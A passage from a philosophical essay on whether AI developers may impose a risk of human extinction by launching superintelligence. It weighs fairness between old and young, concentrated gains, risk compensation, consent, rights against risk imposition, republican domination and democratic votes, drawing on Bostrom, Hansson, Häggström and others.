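Bostrom discusses fair innings only briefly and directs most of his criticism at the full cup view. If years after 70 added nothing, the launch would neither help nor harm Ann, while Ben would lose an expected 19 of his first 70 years. Bostrom thinks people accept this view because they associate old age with pain, loneliness and failing health, which successful AI might cure. Even now, many old people value more time. When researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of their last year they would trade for excellent health, over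 two thirds would part with a month or less. A year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up even less.

This is strong evidence against the full cup view but not against fair innings, as Bostrom's distinction between them implies. On the full cup view, further years are worth little to Ann. Someone who believes in fair innings can agree that she would love another 20 years and still think that Ben, who has lived only 15, should have priority.

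### Equal chances and unequal claims

If Ben's claim to life is stronger than Ann's, an equal chance may no longer be fair. Under Broome's proportional rule, as Sharadin explains it, people who compete for a single good should have chances that match the relative strength of their claims. If strength depended only on the years at stake, Ben's claim would be 14 times as strong as Ann's. In a lottery for a donor heart, Ben should then have about a 93% chance and Ann about 7%, whereas the launch gives them 65% each.

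Many people will deny that claims to life vary like this, since Ann needs to avoid being killed as much as Ben does. Even if claims do vary, lowering Ann's chance of surviving the launch would not help Ben. The proportional rule is more useful for deciding whether and when to launch, which is what Ann and Ben disagree about.

To apply Broome's account of fairness, we need to know whether Ann has a claim to the launch. She would benefit enormously, but in Broome's sense she has a claim to that benefit only if somebody owes it to her. A developer plainly owes Ben a duty not to kill him. It is much less clear that a developer owes Ann a cure for old age. If the developer does not, she has no claim to weigh against Ben's, although her extra years are still a strong reason of another kind to launch.

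A government might owe Ann more than a company does, for instance because she has a right to medical care that the government could speed up. If Ann and Ben both have claims, the government doesn't have to draw lots between launching and never launching. Unlike a heart, which can't be divided between two patients, a launch date can be moved earlier or later, so the government can choose a date that gives some weight to each claim. It can also pay for medical research that would help Ann without endangering Ben.

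### Shared danger and concentrated gains

The calculations so far assume that the benefits of AI reach everybody as soon as the launch succeeds. This assumption matters most for the people Bostrom expects to gain most. If new treatments take ten years to reach Ann's country, she will die before they arrive, so a launch with a 30% risk lowers her life expectancy from 5 years to 3.5 instead of raising it to 17.5. Such delays are a realistic worry. Bostrom notes, when discussing AI short of full superintelligence, that many new treatments must pass long trials and then take more time to reach the whole world.

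Money may be even harder to spread than medicine. The UN's scientific panel has found that AI's wealth is highly concentrated. Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of a leading country might benefit more than others, and that the people who carry out a successful launch might gain disproportionate profits and glory, but he sets these inequalities aside. His prioritarian argument has to account for them, because poor people have more to gain from AI only if they receive the gains.

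In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue that talk of extinction diverts attention from sharing AI's risks and benefits fairly, especially with groups that have been left behind before. They give Mozambique, where about 90% of people lack internet access, as an example of who might miss out. They also point out that AI companies have a financial conflict of interest when they advise the public on AI ethics. But I don't think extinction and distribution are rival subjects, because how the gains are shared affects how much risk each person has reason to accept.

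Suppose one person in 100 invests in AI. Everyone's well-being is 10 today, and death counts as 0. If a launch succeeds, each investor's well-being will rise to 20 and everyone else's to 10.2.

| How people divide the gains | Investor after success | Everyone else after success | Highest risk the investor should accept | Highest risk for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors keep theirs | 20 | 10.2 | 50% | 2.0% |
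| Equal shares | 10.3 | 10.3 | 2.9% | 2.9% |

At a 5% risk and without sharing, the investor's expected well-being rises from 10 to 19, while everyone else's falls to about 9.7. The other 99 can complain that the launch makes their prospects worse, and that it does so for the benefit of someone who faces no more danger than they do.

Equal shares would remove the second complaint but not the first, because a success would then be worth only 10.3 to each person, and a 5% risk would leave everyone's expected well-being at about 9.8. Sharing would have a larger effect on the investor, whose limit would fall from 50% to 2.9%, because someone who must share the gains equally has no reason to accept a greater risk than everyone else would. This may be a better argument for sharing than the small amount it adds to other people's prospects.

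The example moves well-being from one person to another without loss. In practice, a dollar usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so sharing money could raise other people's limits by more than the example shows. If AI made the world far richer, equal shares might make a 5% risk worth taking for nearly everyone.

### Paying people for the risk

Developers could pay each person enough to make up for the danger, instead of sharing everything equally. Adler and colleagues explain that economists price small risks using the value of a statistical life, which is the rate at which a person trades money against her chance of survival. Multiplying this value by the change in risk gives an approximate payment. If the value averaged $1 million worldwide, a 1% risk would call for $10,000 per person, or $80 trillion for 8 billion people. The $1 million is only an illustration, and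 the method works best for much smaller risks. People may demand far more per percentage point as the danger grows, and some might refuse a large risk at any price.

These payments would also be very unequal. The value of a statistical life rises steeply with income, because a rich person can spare more money for safety. If it were $5 million for an investor and $100,000 for a farmer, the investor would receive $50,000 for bearing a 1% risk and the farmer would receive $1,000. The farmer could reasonably complain that the developer had put a lower price on her life. Adler and colleagues find that with moderate priority for the worse off, the social value of reducing a risk hardly depends on income. That fits better with paying everyone the same amount, or with paying poor people more.

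The timing of payments also matters. A company that injures someone usually pays afterwards, but after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or be paid, so compensation would have to be for the risk rather than the harm. If people receive it before the launch, they can at least spend it while they wait. If developers promise to pay only after a success, only survivors will collect, so the promise has to be good enough in advance to justify the chance of dying first.

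People would also have to trust that promise. A company that controlled a successful superintelligence might be too powerful for any court to make it keep its word. Governments might share the gains at home but not abroad. In the online discussion of his paper, Bostrom observed that voters and governments care relatively little about people in other countries. A binding arrangement made before the launch, such as public ownership of part of each company or a fund that pays everyone a dividend, would be more credible than a pledge that depended on the winner's goodwill.

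Some of the gains can't be shared. Häggström suspects that ambition and glory motivate at least one leading AI executive more than money does. Taxing profits would do little to make such a person more cautious. Even if everyone else received an equal share of the money, they would still be risking their lives partly for that person's place in history.

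## Who may impose a risk on everyone

Even if a developer's launch gave everyone the same odds, the same amount to lose and the same amount to gain, a few people would still have made the decision for everyone else. Häggström's taxi driver avoids this objection by asking his passengers whether he should try to jump the bridge. If he accelerated without asking, their chance of dying would still be 1%, but they could also object that the choice wasn't his to make.

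Häggström thinks AI developers have an even stronger duty of restraint than the driver. They don't know the probability of disaster, they are risking billions of lives instead of four, and they haven't asked the people they endanger. He grants that a new AI model could do far more good than saving five minutes on a taxi ride. But even a very large benefit doesn't settle who should decide whether to take the risk.

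He also describes a precedent. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Most thought it very unlikely, and three of them studied the question more closely. In their report, dated 1946, after the test had taken place, they still called further work "highly desirable". We now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire. A farmer in Argentina could still have objected that a few scientists and officials, who didn't know that for certain, had decided on their own to risk his life. His objection isn't about unequal odds, because the physicists would have died with him.

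### Asking every passenger

The most direct remedy is to ask each person for consent, as doctors do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a single patient with no expertise can veto some medical interventions, even against the will of many other people. Under the same rule, the developer would need all 8 billion people to agree to a launch. If one person in a million refused, there would be 8,000 refusals, and any one of them would stop the launch.

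*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004) explains that a general right to veto risks imposed by others would create "a society of stalemates". You could forbid me to drive in your town because I might run you over, and I could forbid you to heat your house with coal because the smoke might make me ill. Häggström also draws on Hansson for the other half of the problem, that anything weaker than a veto isn't informed consent because people can't opt out.

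This is a strong argument against a veto over every risk, but a weaker one against a veto over risks of extinction. Very few projects have a serious chance of killing everyone, so people could refuse those and still keep their cars and coal fires. But it is hard to decide which projects qualify. In 2008, some people feared that a new particle collider near Geneva would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, and a few of them went to court to stop it. If fear alone were enough to trigger the veto, one mistaken person could block almost anything. If the fear has to be reasonable, somebody must judge whether it is, and that person's judgement replaces everyone else's consent.

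Philosophers sometimes turn instead to hypothetical consent, asking what people would agree to if they thought about it fairly. Hansson doubts that this gives an answer, because reasonable people deal with risk in different ways. For example, they differ in the highest risk of extinction they would accept, and nobody has shown which of them would have to change their limit. Even if the developer correctly guessed what everyone would say, people might still want to be asked, just as the taxi passengers might want the driver to ask them.

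### Russian roulette and toast

A right not to be put at risk would explain why asking permission matters, since only the person who has a right can waive it. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, begins with somebody playing Russian roulette on a sleeping man. The gun doesn't fire, and the man never finds out. He is unharmed, but the player has surely violated his rights.

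Almost everything we do puts somebody at risk. If I make toast, there is a tiny chance that I will start a fire that kills my neighbour, but she has no right that I refrain. Giving people a right only against risks above some threshold, such as one in 500,000, would treat morally very different acts alike. Suppose someone playing Russian roulette with another person's life first picks one of 100,000 six-chambered revolvers at random, only one of which holds a bullet. The risk is now one in 600,000, so the other person would have no right against the trigger being pulled, just as my neighbour has no right against my making toast.

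Thresholds also work badly for pollution. If someone dumps a chemical in a river and a million people downstream each face an independent one-in-a-million risk of harm, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of them is harmed, although nobody's own risk reaches the threshold. Perfect correlation removes this problem, but not the one with the revolvers. When everyone lives or dies together, the chance that somebody dies is the same as each person's own chance, so a limit on one is a limit on the other.

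The philosopher David McCarthy accepts that making toast infringes the neighbour's right and holds that good enough reasons can justify doing so. Smith replies that a right can't be worth much if a wish for toast outweighs it. He measures risk in a second way, by how much special explanation the harm would need. If the gun kills the sleeping man, his death needs no special explanation, however many revolvers there were. If the toaster kills the neighbour, something must have gone wrong, such as faulty wiring or a gas leak. Smith proposes that we have a right not to be exposed to harms that would need little or no such explanation.

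Applying Smith's test to AI requires knowing whether a murderous system would be a normal result of training, which researchers dispute. Some think developers can't control which goals their systems acquire. If so, such a system is normal in the way that a bullet in the firing chamber is a normal result of spinning the cylinder, and a launch would violate people's rights even if the probability of extinction were very low. Others think extinction would take a series of unlikely failures, which would make a launch more like using a toaster. Developers can't use the test to decide which view is right, and they can't learn what normally happens from earlier launches because no one has launched a superintelligence before.

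Hansson instead starts with a right not to be put at risk and asks when other considerations override it. A rule that nobody may endanger you unless you benefit personally would ban all traffic, because you gain nothing from a stranger's trip to work. But you do gain from a system in which everyone may drive. The exchange can also be less direct. You may live near a factory that makes something you never buy, while people elsewhere live near one that makes something you do buy. Hansson notes that such a system could leave one class with all the dangerous jobs and only a marginal benefit, so his final rule permits a risk to someone only if it belongs to a fair system of shared risk-taking that leaves her better off.

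Driving passes this test easily if the roads are reasonably safe. AI development probably fails it now, because the gains are so concentrated. But if a launch improved everyone's prospects and the developer shared the gains fairly, it could pass even if nobody had been asked. Hansson's rule protects the farmer in Argentina from a bad bargain, but it doesn't clearly give him a say when a few people design the system he will be part of.

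### Living at someone else's discretion

The farmer has no control over the people who could kill him. Philosophers in the republican tradition (unrelated to the US party) call his condition domination. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces the idea back to Roman thought, in which a slave was the clearest example of an unfree person. Even a slave whose kind master never interferes is unfree, because the master could change his mind.

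Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, extend this to risk. They give the example of Chandler, Arizona, where residents protested in 2018 against trials of self-driving taxis. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his mother complained, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test." Maheshwari and Nyholm think the company running the trials dominated her family, even though it didn't injure them. It had power over their safety, they depended on how it used that power, and they couldn't control it. Dependence is worse when it is harder to escape, and nobody can move out of range of an event that kills everyone on Earth.

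Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, use the same idea to sort relationships between AI developers and other people. For any risk, they ask who decides, who benefits and who bears the danger. They take the three roles from Hansson and the ways of combining them from the philosopher Jonathan Wolff. The last row below applies their questions to a shared gamble with extinction, a case they don't discuss.

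| Example | Who decides | Who benefits | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hermit goes swimming alone | The hermit | The hermit | The hermit |
| A passenger rides in a robotaxi | The developer | The passenger | The passenger |
| A firm promises to pay its users' legal costs | The firm | The users | The firm |
| A developer profits from a design tool that may injure the workers who make its products | The developer | The developer | The workers |
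| A regulator approves a factory | The regulator | The factory's customers | The factory's neighbours |
| A developer launches superintelligence | The developer | Everyone, if it succeeds | Everyone |

In the last row, the developer has all three roles, like the hermit. Everyone else shares the danger and the benefits but not the decision.

Depending on a decision-maker doesn't always mean being dominated by them. Douglas and colleagues point out that the robotaxi's passengers chose to get in, and that the developer is accountable to them. Pedestrians and other drivers made no such choice, and can only keep the car off their streets by campaigning for a law against it. Laws, professional duties and the threat of being held accountable for the results can all limit a developer's power. Some of these limits would fail in the case of extinction, because there would be no court left to order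 compensation and no company left to pay it. An effective limit would have to apply before the launch, for example by giving a public body the authority to stop it.

The main objection to this account is that domination seems to be everywhere. Any driver who passes you could swerve on to the pavement, and Pettit says that in this tradition any degree of domination reduces a person's freedom. Maheshwari and Nyholm can answer that domination comes in degrees, and that the law gives the driver strong reasons not to swerve. But a public body with the authority to stop a launch would also have great power over everybody, including the people who might die without AI. Whoever decides about a launch will dominate everyone else unless those people have some control over the decision. Pettit also discusses the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who sympathises with much of republicanism but in 2023 challenged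 the weight it gives non-domination in deciding what the law and the state should do.

### If the developers would die too

AI developers might reply that they are taking the same risk as everyone else, because if their system causes human extinction, they and their families will die too. This reply has some force. People who profit from a danger have less reason to be careful when it falls only on others, but developers with no shelter to retreat to face the danger themselves.

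Sharing a risk also partly answers a moral objection to imposing it. *Imposing Risks*, an article on the ethics of endangering other people, distinguishes two ways that doing so can spoil a relationship, through domination and through exploitation, which means taking unfair advantage of somebody's vulnerability. A factory owner who lives upwind of his own chimney exploits the people downwind. If a developer has as much to lose as everyone else and no more to gain, it is hard to see whom he is exploiting. But in practice he may have far more to gain, and then he can still be exploiting others by risking their lives for a fortune he won't share, even though he risks his own life too.

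Domination remains even if the gains are equal. Maheshwari and Nyholm imagine two drunk drivers speeding towards each other. The drivers face the same danger and have equal status, but they dominate each other because each has power over the other's life. Facing the same risk as your victim is therefore no defence. A developer's position is even harder to defend, because the drivers at least have equal power over each other, while the public can't subject the developer to a comparable gamble at will.

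The example also shows that this complaint need not be comparative. Neither driver is worse off than the other, yet each can object to how the other treats him. If one driver had a say over both cars and the other had none, the driver without a say would also have a comparative complaint.

The developer also differs from everyone else in having chosen the risk. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, uses the example of a hermit who swims alone for pleasure, although he might drown. If nobody else will be affected, there is little to object to. It would be quite different if the hermit dragged a stranger into the water with him, and the fact that he might drown too would do little to justify it.

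Willingness to share a danger isn't good evidence that the danger is small. Häggström suggests several reasons why the heads of AI companies continue, including a belief that their company must get there first and a culture of confidence that they can handle the problem. Someone with those beliefs might sincerely risk his own life on a system that most people would refuse to launch.

### A vote on the gamble

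Democracies impose decisions on people who didn't all agree to them by giving everyone an equal vote, and Häggström proposes something similar. He accepts that individual informed consent doesn't suit large projects, but thinks that developers still need the public's collective consent and that going ahead without it looks like an injustice to everybody. He would want elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, but in 2025 he saw neither condition met.

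Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once seemed to agree. In a 2016 interview quoted in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, he said the company planned to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board. He added that if he weren't involved, he would wonder why the people at OpenAI got to decide what happened to him. According to the essay, no such board ever appeared.

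A vote would meet the objection better than any of the alternatives considered so far. It wouldn't let one person block everything, and it would give the farmer in Argentina as much control as the developer has. Vong's procedural claims concern how an official shares out chances of a good, so they would have to be extended to cover this kind of control. One common worry about majorities is that they will impose burdens on other people, for example by voting to put a waste dump in somebody else's valley. That worry is less serious when everyone shares the risk, because anyone who votes to risk extinction also risks her own life.

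Plato argued that people who need governing should go to those who know how to govern, just as the sick should go to a doctor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a central reply relies on a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If each of 10,001 voters has a 51% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are independent, the majority has about a 98% chance of being right. But if each voter has a 49% chance, the majority has only about a 2% chance. Voters who all get their information from the same few experts don't make independent mistakes, so even the 98% figure is too high for votes about AI. The majority's accuracy matters less if the point of voting is to give people control. Experts may know better than the public how likely extinction is, but they have no special knowledge of how large a risk each person is willing to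 take.

Borders are a bigger obstacle. Suppose every American voted to let a US company launch. Only about 4% of the people who might die would have consented. The other 96% would be no better placed than if the company had decided alone. An agreement between governments would include more of them, but many people live under governments they can't remove. Young children can't vote anywhere, although they have the most years to lose.

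People who lose an ordinary election can also try to reverse the result at the next one. If the launch goes wrong, there won't be a next one, which is a reason to require more than a bare majority. But a higher threshold makes it easier for a minority to stop the launch, and some members of the majority may die while they wait. Critics of extending informed consent beyond medicine object that people who can only accept or reject a finished proposal have no part in shaping it. A yes-or-no referendum has the same problem, because it gives voters no way to say they would prefer a slower launch, more safety research, or medical AI without superintelligence.

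### The patients who want the operation

If a launch is like risky surgery, as Bostrom suggests, the surgeon is about to operate on 8 billion people without asking them. A competent patient may refuse an operation even when her doctors are sure it would help her. So even an accurate calculation that a launch would lengthen people's lives doesn't give anyone permission to go ahead, though people should be given that information before they are asked to consent.

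But the objection also applies to refusing a launch. A heart patient who refuses surgery gives up only her own chance of a longer life, whereas if Ben, who is 15, refuses a launch on everyone's behalf, he also gives up the chance of Ann, who is 80. Nobody asked Ann whether she was willing to die of old age to keep Ben safe. Hansson says that actual consent gives little guidance when all the options carry risks and everyone claims a right not to bear the risks that others prefer.

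Ben can point out that not launching leaves Ann with an illness that nobody gave her, whereas launching might kill him. Most people think killing is worse than failing to save. This answers Ann's complaint against a developer who decides not to launch, but it only partly answers her complaint against a government that forbids a launch the developer wanted. The government is then like someone who stops a willing surgeon from treating a willing patient, which may still be right if the operation could kill everyone else in the hospital.

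Knutsson gives an example that helps weigh the two complaints. You are driving a badly injured person to hospital, and you go faster than usual to spare her a lifetime of chronic pain. This slightly increases the danger to pedestrians, who haven't agreed to it, but it seems right. It would be wrong to drive like that just to give somebody more intense pleasure. So a serious enough need can justify a small risk to people who had no say. If a launch had a one in a million chance of killing everyone, Ann could reasonably compare it to the drive to the hospital. If the chance were 10%, the launch would be like driving in a way that gave every pedestrian in town a one in ten chance of death, and Ann's need wouldn't entitle you to do that without asking them.

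A veto would give Ben control over Ann's chances, and an unauthorised launch would give the developer control over both of theirs. With an equal vote, Ann can at least try to persuade other people. If she loses, she will have had as much say as Ben, but that may be little comfort because she is less likely to live until the next vote.

### Demands for public approval

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from AI, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely, and strong public support for building it. Lifting the ban would depend on whether the public accepted the risk as well as on its size, so a developer who proved that its system was safe would still need public support. The statement didn't specify how much support would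 count as strong, or in which countries.

The 2026 essay in Truthdig makes a similar demand more angrily, calling the race to build superintelligence a form of tyranny. It gives the example of a fertiliser company whose head announces that a new product might explode and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would presumably stop the company without waiting for a referendum. A commentary in Common Dreams objects that AI companies aren't democratic institutions, and that they are building systems that could reorganise work and political power without the consent of the people affected. That objection would apply even if there were no risk of extinction.

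Polls suggest that many Americans are uneasy about AI. Truthdig cites a 2026 Pew study in which half of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and 10% were more excited than concerned. In surveys by the jobs site Glassdoor, the share of US employees with a favourable opinion of AI fell from 81% in 2019 to 43%. Häggström wrote in 2025 that earlier polls suggested a silent majority, at least in the West, wanted to slow the race to superintelligence.

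These results are good evidence against the claim that the public has quietly agreed to the risk. Using a chatbot doesn't count as agreement either, just as hailing a robotaxi doesn't give its developer permission to endanger pedestrians. But the polls don't show that people have refused. Someone can be more concerned than excited about AI and still want the medicine it might bring, and a person who wants to slow the race might want a delay of six months or of 60 years. Truthdig's prediction that the public would probably vote to end the whole enterprise goes beyond its evidence. People may dislike AI because of its effect on their jobs or on the quality of what they read online, without having formed a view about extinction.

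Even a perfect poll would differ from consent. A patient who tells a researcher that she would probably agree to an operation has not consented to it. A poll of 1,000 people also gives the rest of the country no say, and those who answer don't expect their answers to settle the matter. If 90% said they would accept a 5% risk, a developer would have learned something about public opinion, but it would still need a process that people recognised as authorising the launch, and it would still have to justify the risk to the other 10%.

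A legislature can provide such a process, at least within one country. If the US Congress banned superintelligence, elected representatives would be refusing the gamble on behalf of US voters, but they would also be deciding for sick people abroad who might want to take it. Rejecting a ban wouldn't amount to permitting a launch, because legislators might vote against the ban for other reasons, such as fear that its wording would also cover harmless systems.
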